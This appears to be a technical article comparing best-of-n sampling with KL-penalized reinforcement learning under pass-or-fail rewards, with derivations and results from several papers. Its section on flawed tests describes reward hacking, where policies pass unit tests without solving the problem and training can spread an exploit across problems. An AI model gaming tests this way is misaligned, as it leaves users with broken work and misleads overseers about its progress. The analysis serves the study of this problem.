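Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while KL-penalized RL also uses the gaps between them. A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so there is only one gap. The order of the rewards and the size of the gap then carry the same information, and the two methods have the same target distributions.

### The same target for both methods

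Let p be the probability that one response from π_ref passes. Best-of-n fails only if all n draws fail, so it succeeds with probability

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Several draws may pass the check and tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, passing responses keep the proportions they had relative to each other under π_ref, and so do failing ones. Selection only moves probability from the failing group to the passing group.

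The optimum of KL-penalized RL has the same form. Exponential tilting multiplies the weight of every passing response by e^(1/β) and leaves the failing ones alone, so the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), rise by a factor of e^(1/β). The two targets are identical when they pass equally often, which happens when

$$e^{1/\beta} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}$$

On a given prompt with p between 0 and 1, each n above 1 therefore matches exactly one β. Take p = 0.1 and n = 8. All eight draws fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so best-of-8 succeeds 57% of the time. The odds of passing rise from 0.11 to 1.32, a factor of 11.9, and the matching β is 1/log 11.9, or about 0.40. The KL divergence of both policies from π_ref is

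$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0.99 - 0.32 = 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

The usual formula gives 1.20 nats because it assumes that no two responses tie. On a harder prompt with p = 0.01, the true value is only 0.09 nats, because all eight draws usually fail and best-of-8 then returns an ordinary failing response.

No policy passes more often than the RL optimum at the same KL, so best-of-n is now exactly on the reward-KL frontier for each prompt. A developer can also stop drawing at the first pass, because no later draw can score higher. This doesn't change the output distribution, and in the example it reduces the average number of draws from 8 to 5.7.

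### A limit of log(1/p)

Under either target, a passing response can be at most 1/p times as likely as under π_ref, which happens when passing responses have all the probability. KL divergence from π_ref averages the log of this ratio over the policy's responses, so it can't exceed log(1/p). For p = 0.1, this bound is 2.3 nats, no matter how large n is or how small β is.

A trained policy can exceed the log(1/p) limit by changing the proportions among passing responses. If it always gives one correct answer that π_ref gave once in a million tries, its KL is 13.8 nats. With p = 0.1, the limit is 2.3 nats, so at least 11.5 of those nats added no reward. A measured KL above log(1/p) on a prompt therefore shows that the policy moved further from π_ref than its reward required. A developer can estimate p by sampling from π_ref.

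The β that matches a given n depends on p, so it can differ from prompt to prompt. The table compares best-of-8 with the RL optimum at the β that matches it when p = 0.1.

| p | Best-of-8 succeeds | β that matches best-of-8 | RL optimum with β = 0.40 succeeds | KL limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.18 | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 0.40 | 57.0% | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.47 | 10.7% | 4.61 |
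| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.48 | 1.2% | 6.91 |

With a single β, RL does better than best-of-8 on hard prompts and worse on easy ones. In practice β is often much smaller. The experiments in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* use β = 0.01, which multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰. The target policy then passes almost every time on any prompt that π_ref has a realistic chance of solving. At p = 0.1, best-of-n would need n ≈ 930 to match it.

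### What still separates the methods

Best-of-n needs the checker for every query, but most real requests come without one, as Sriraman and Block point out. RL uses the checker only during training, and its gains can carry over to new prompts. In *The Best of N Worlds*, GRPO training on programming problems from CodeContests raised the share of problems the model solved with one response from 21.1% to 26.8% on LiveCodeBench, a separate collection.

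When no checker is available at answer time, best-of-n needs a learned substitute. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) describes two ways to use known answers to training problems. A developer can train the policy on them directly, or train a verifier to predict correctness and use it to choose among samples on new problems. Each approach depends on the trained model, whether policy or verifier, generalizing to new problems.

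Best-of-n can make poor use of extra samples when the verifier is weak. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) tested models trained with ordinary RL as judges of candidate answers. Best-of-n with these judges did significantly worse than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. When RL training also taught the model to verify answers, best-of-n became the best strategy. The trained verifier also worked on answers from the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, although it had learned from the RL model's answers.

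Neither method works well on a prompt where p, the chance that a single response passes, is close to zero. At p = 0.001, a group of eight responses contains a pass only 0.8% of the time. Best-of-8 succeeds only in those cases, and GRPO with groups of eight learns from the prompt only then. But RL, unlike best-of-n, can raise p on such a prompt by training on other prompts.

An experiment with Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification, suggests how large this effect can be. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), RL raised the model's average reward on validation problems from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. The reward gave partial credit for code that built but didn't verify, so the model could learn from attempts that a pass-or-fail reward would have scored as zero. The partial credit also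 means that 0.581 is not the share of problems solved.

### A flawed test is still a proxy

The Dafny training later showed signs of overoptimization. According to the paper, its reward curve measures progress as scored by the verifier pipeline, which may not be progress on the original tasks. A unit test has the same weakness if code can pass it without solving the problem.

With pass-or-fail rewards, a false pass only ties with a genuine one, whereas under a learned reward model a rare, overrated response can outscore every good one and dominate the selected responses as n grows. Suppose 10% of responses solve a problem and another 1% exploit a gap in its tests. At every n and every β, about 91% of the passing responses from either target are genuine, so the true success rate rises with n and levels off at that percentage.

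On a harder problem, genuine solutions might make up only 0.1% of responses while the exploit still makes up 1%. Then 91% of the passes are false, whatever the value of n. Policy-gradient training can make this worse because it tends to raise the probability of common passing responses faster than that of rare ones. Because the weights are shared across problems, training can also spread an exploit from one problem to others where it works, whereas best-of-n finds it separately on each prompt.

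### Selected samples against trained models

When tests choose the response, best-of-n succeeds if at least one of n samples passes. Researchers call the share of problems solved this way pass@n, and many papers report it for models before and after RL. *The Best of N Worlds* does so for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. GRPO used the fraction of tests passed as its reward, but the table shows the share of problems on which a response passed every test.

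| Model and selection | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one response | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| RL model, one response | 25.7% | 26.8% |
| Starting model, best of 2 | 27.4% | 28.3% |
| RL model, best of 128 | 51.6% | 49.3% |
| Starting model, best of 128 | 54.1% | 51.0% |

The better of two samples from the starting model, selected using the tests, beat one sample from the trained model. The same tests were used to select the sample and to grade it, so the comparison shows the value of having the tests at answer time. A user without them would get only the one-response results. The RL run was also short, at one epoch over 2,490 problems. After four epochs, a single response from the trained model passed an average of 42.8% of the tests for a CodeContests problem, between the starting model's best of 2 (41.1%) and best of 4 (48.5%).

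Strict rewards did worse in this setup. When responses in GRPO training earned a reward of 1 only for passing every test, the share of CodeContests problems solved fell from 21.1% to 9.2% with one response and from 54.1% to 22.7% with 128 responses. The exact target for a pass-or-fail reward can't lower success on any prompt, so training must have failed to approach it.

In a different comparison, both methods can use the checker on the test problem itself. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single test problem for 50 steps of 512 samples each, then kept the best solution found at any step. They compared this with best-of-25,600, which drew the same number of samples from the same model without training it. In the most detailed test, the task was to write a fast GPU program for a matrix operation used in the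 protein-folding model AlphaFold. Correct programs earned a reward proportional to their speed, and incorrect ones earned 0.

The team varied the training objective and whether the model could start from its earlier solutions. One objective was the ordinary average reward. The other was

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{sR}\right]$$

where R is the reward and s controls how strongly the objective favors the highest rewards. The table shows the runtime of the fastest program in microseconds.

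| Training objective | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts can build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 (best-of-25,600) | 2,061 |
| Average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Exponential objective, s adjusted during training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Ordinary RL improved on best-of-n by only 0.4%. Building on earlier solutions made a much larger difference, even without training. Adding training helped substantially when its objective favored the best results, and the final program beat the fastest human entry, which ran in 1,371 microseconds. The table reports the best program from each run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

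On other problems, best-of-25,600 came closer to the full method. On a combinatorics problem posed by Erdős in 1955, where smaller values are better, it found a bound of 0.380906, compared with 0.380876 for the full method and a previous record of 0.380924. In a programming contest on scheduling, best-of-25,600 scored 772 million points and the full method scored 848 million. These comparisons include the reuse of earlier solutions, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

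*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) favors sampling more strongly. Barnes gave best-of-64 and up to five GRPO steps the same budget of 320 samples across five GPU programming tasks, again with gpt-oss-120b. On every task, at least one of the 64 samples was a correct program that ran faster than the baseline. Training reached 30.6%, but this is the share of individual samples that succeeded, so it isn't directly comparable to the best-of-64 result.

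The comparison of individual samples has a problem too. On a second set of five tasks, the untrained checkpoint succeeded on 36.9% of samples in the best-of-64 test but 17.5% in the training test, so something other than training must have differed between the tests. Within the training test, one training step lowered the rate from 17.5% to 16.3%, so there is little sign that brief training helped. The starting model had also been trained with RL on 80 similar tasks, so the experiment doesn't include a model without RL training.

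### Why the best of many samples can get worse

In the Qwen coding experiment, GRPO raised the success rate with one sample but lowered it with best-of-128. *The Best of N Worlds* cites a similar result from Yue and colleagues (2025) on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, where the RL model did better with one sample and the starting model did better with many.

On a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that one response passes. This rises whenever p does, even if the passing responses become less varied. So if best-of-k success averaged over prompts declines, p must have fallen on some of them. Ordinary RL can cause this because it maximizes average reward, and gains on other prompts can outweigh those losses.

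Suppose training raises p from 50% to 90% on an easy prompt and lowers it from 2% to 0.1% on a hard one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, one response | 50% | 90% |
| Hard prompt, one response | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average, one response | 26% | 45% |
| Easy prompt, best of 128 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard prompt, best of 128 | 92.5% | 12.0% |
| Average, best of 128 | 96% | 56% |

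Best-of-128 already solved the easy prompt, so the gain there doesn't improve its results, but the small loss on the hard prompt makes them much worse.

With graded rewards, the best score can fall even on a single prompt. For example, a safe approach might always pass 60% of the tests, while a risky one passes all of them one time in ten and otherwise none. The safe approach has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.1, but a policy that switches to it entirely can never score above 0.6, however many samples a developer draws. In the Qwen experiment, GRPO made the model's responses more predictable. That fits this explanation but doesn't show how much of the decline came from such switches.

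### Training for the best of k

Farid Bagirov and colleagues at JetBrains Research proposed a remedy in *The Best of N Worlds* in October 2025. They train for max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses. With pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient is

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The factor in front of ∇p changes how much each prompt counts. In ordinary RL, the factor is 1 for every prompt. For k = 8, it is 6.9 at p = 0.02 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on prompts that the model rarely solves.

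For graded rewards, the method draws m responses to a prompt and considers every possible group of k among them. Each response earns the highest reward in every group that contains it, divided by the total number of groups. With the responses sorted from lowest to highest reward, its new reward is

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}\, r_i + \sum_{j>i}\binom{j-2}{k-2}\, r_j\right]$$

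where a binomial coefficient is zero if its lower number exceeds its upper one. The first term counts the groups in which response i is the best, and the sum counts those in which a better response j is. The training program then subtracts the average as usual. With m = 4 and k = 2, the weights before rescaling are:

| Original reward | Weight in ordinary training | New reward | Weight in max@2 training |
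|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.55 | 0.50 | +0.13 |

Ordinary training makes the response with reward 0.6 more likely. Max@2 training leaves it alone and reinforces only the best one.

In an earlier paper, Walder and Karkhanis derived this gradient for samples from the current policy. Bagirov and colleagues extend it to samples from a slightly older policy, which training programs often reuse. An exact correction would multiply k probability ratios for every possible group, which takes too much computation. They instead assume that each ratio is close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms, which again gives a formula with simple counts.

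The table shows the average percentage of tests passed by one response and by the best of 128. Both training methods ran for one epoch and reused each batch three times.

| Model | CodeContests, 1 → best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 → best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 → 71.0 | 26.6 → 59.8 |
| GRPO | 40.1 → 70.1 | 34.3 → 60.8 |
| Max@k training | 37.0 → 71.8 | 33.8 → 61.6 |

Max@k training improved the best-of-128 score but lowered single-response performance somewhat, and its gains over GRPO were small. On LiveCodeBench, ordinary GRPO with the same reuse reached 62.7 after four epochs, so training longer can matter more than changing the objective.

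The method also raised the best-of-128 score from 24.1 to 27.8 on LiveBench, from 22.6 to 25.5 on CodeForces, and from 61.9 to 71.0 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. It beat four other ways of training for the best of several samples by a statistically significant margin on four of the five problem collections. The large gain on MBPP may be partly due to format. The team had adapted the MBPP tests to an input and output format, and a single response from the starting model passed only 7% of them, which is surprisingly low for basic problems.

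### One trained response against the best of n

Max@k training assumes that the developer will keep drawing several samples. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026), Xuanchang Zhang and Tong Zhang ask when one response from a trained policy can match the best of n from the behavior policy (π_beh), which produced the training data.

Their method starts from the condition that identifies the RL optimum. For the optimal policy, the adjusted reward r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt. The loss compares the adjusted rewards R of m responses to the same prompt. With a bar for the average over those m responses, it is

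$$\beta \log \overline{e^{R/\beta}} \;-\; \overline{R}$$

This is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal, and positive otherwise. The responses can come from an older policy, and the loss doesn't need to weight them by the ratio of new to old probabilities.

Let J_n(π) be the expected reward of best-of-n from π, so J₁(π) is the expected reward of a single response. For rewards between 0 and 1, the Gibbs-gap bound is

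$$J_n(\pi_{\text{beh}}) - J_1(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \kappa\left[\beta\,(\log m + \Gamma) + C\,L\right]$$

L is the average loss, and C limits how many times more likely any response can be under the trained policy than under π_beh. Γ measures how unevenly the probabilities under π_ref and π_beh differ, and is zero when the two policies are the same. κ is at most the larger of n/(m − 1) and 1.

With m = 8, β = 0.01, Γ = 0 and zero loss, one response from the trained policy is guaranteed to come within 2.1 percentage points of best-of-7. For best-of-64, the guarantee is only within 19 points, because κ can be as large as 64/7.

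Even a small loss may make the bound useless, because C can be very large for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. A loss of 0.0001 would then add more than 2 to the bound, although rewards never exceed 1.

The paper's second guarantee avoids this problem by replacing π_ref with the current policy after each round of training. T perfect rounds at a given β are equivalent to one round at β/T. For pass-or-fail rewards, Zhang and Zhang prove that a single response from the final policy can approach best-of-n from the initial policy, if each round fits its target accurately and every token's probability stays close to its value under that round's reference.

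The proof requires β to be more than twice the maximum response length in tokens. With 1,000-token responses, β must exceed 2,000, and even a perfectly optimized round multiplies the odds of passing by at most 1.0005. Matching best-of-8 at p = 0.1 would take about 5,000 rounds. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which ran for 8,000 updates with β = 0.01 and a new reference every 160 updates.

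In those experiments, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 46.6% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with Gibbs-gap training, compared with 42.6% for GRPO. When the reference was not replaced, Gibbs-gap training reached only 33.0%. Replacing the reference probably helps because a recent reference makes each target easier for the network to fit. A stronger target is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the first target at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰.
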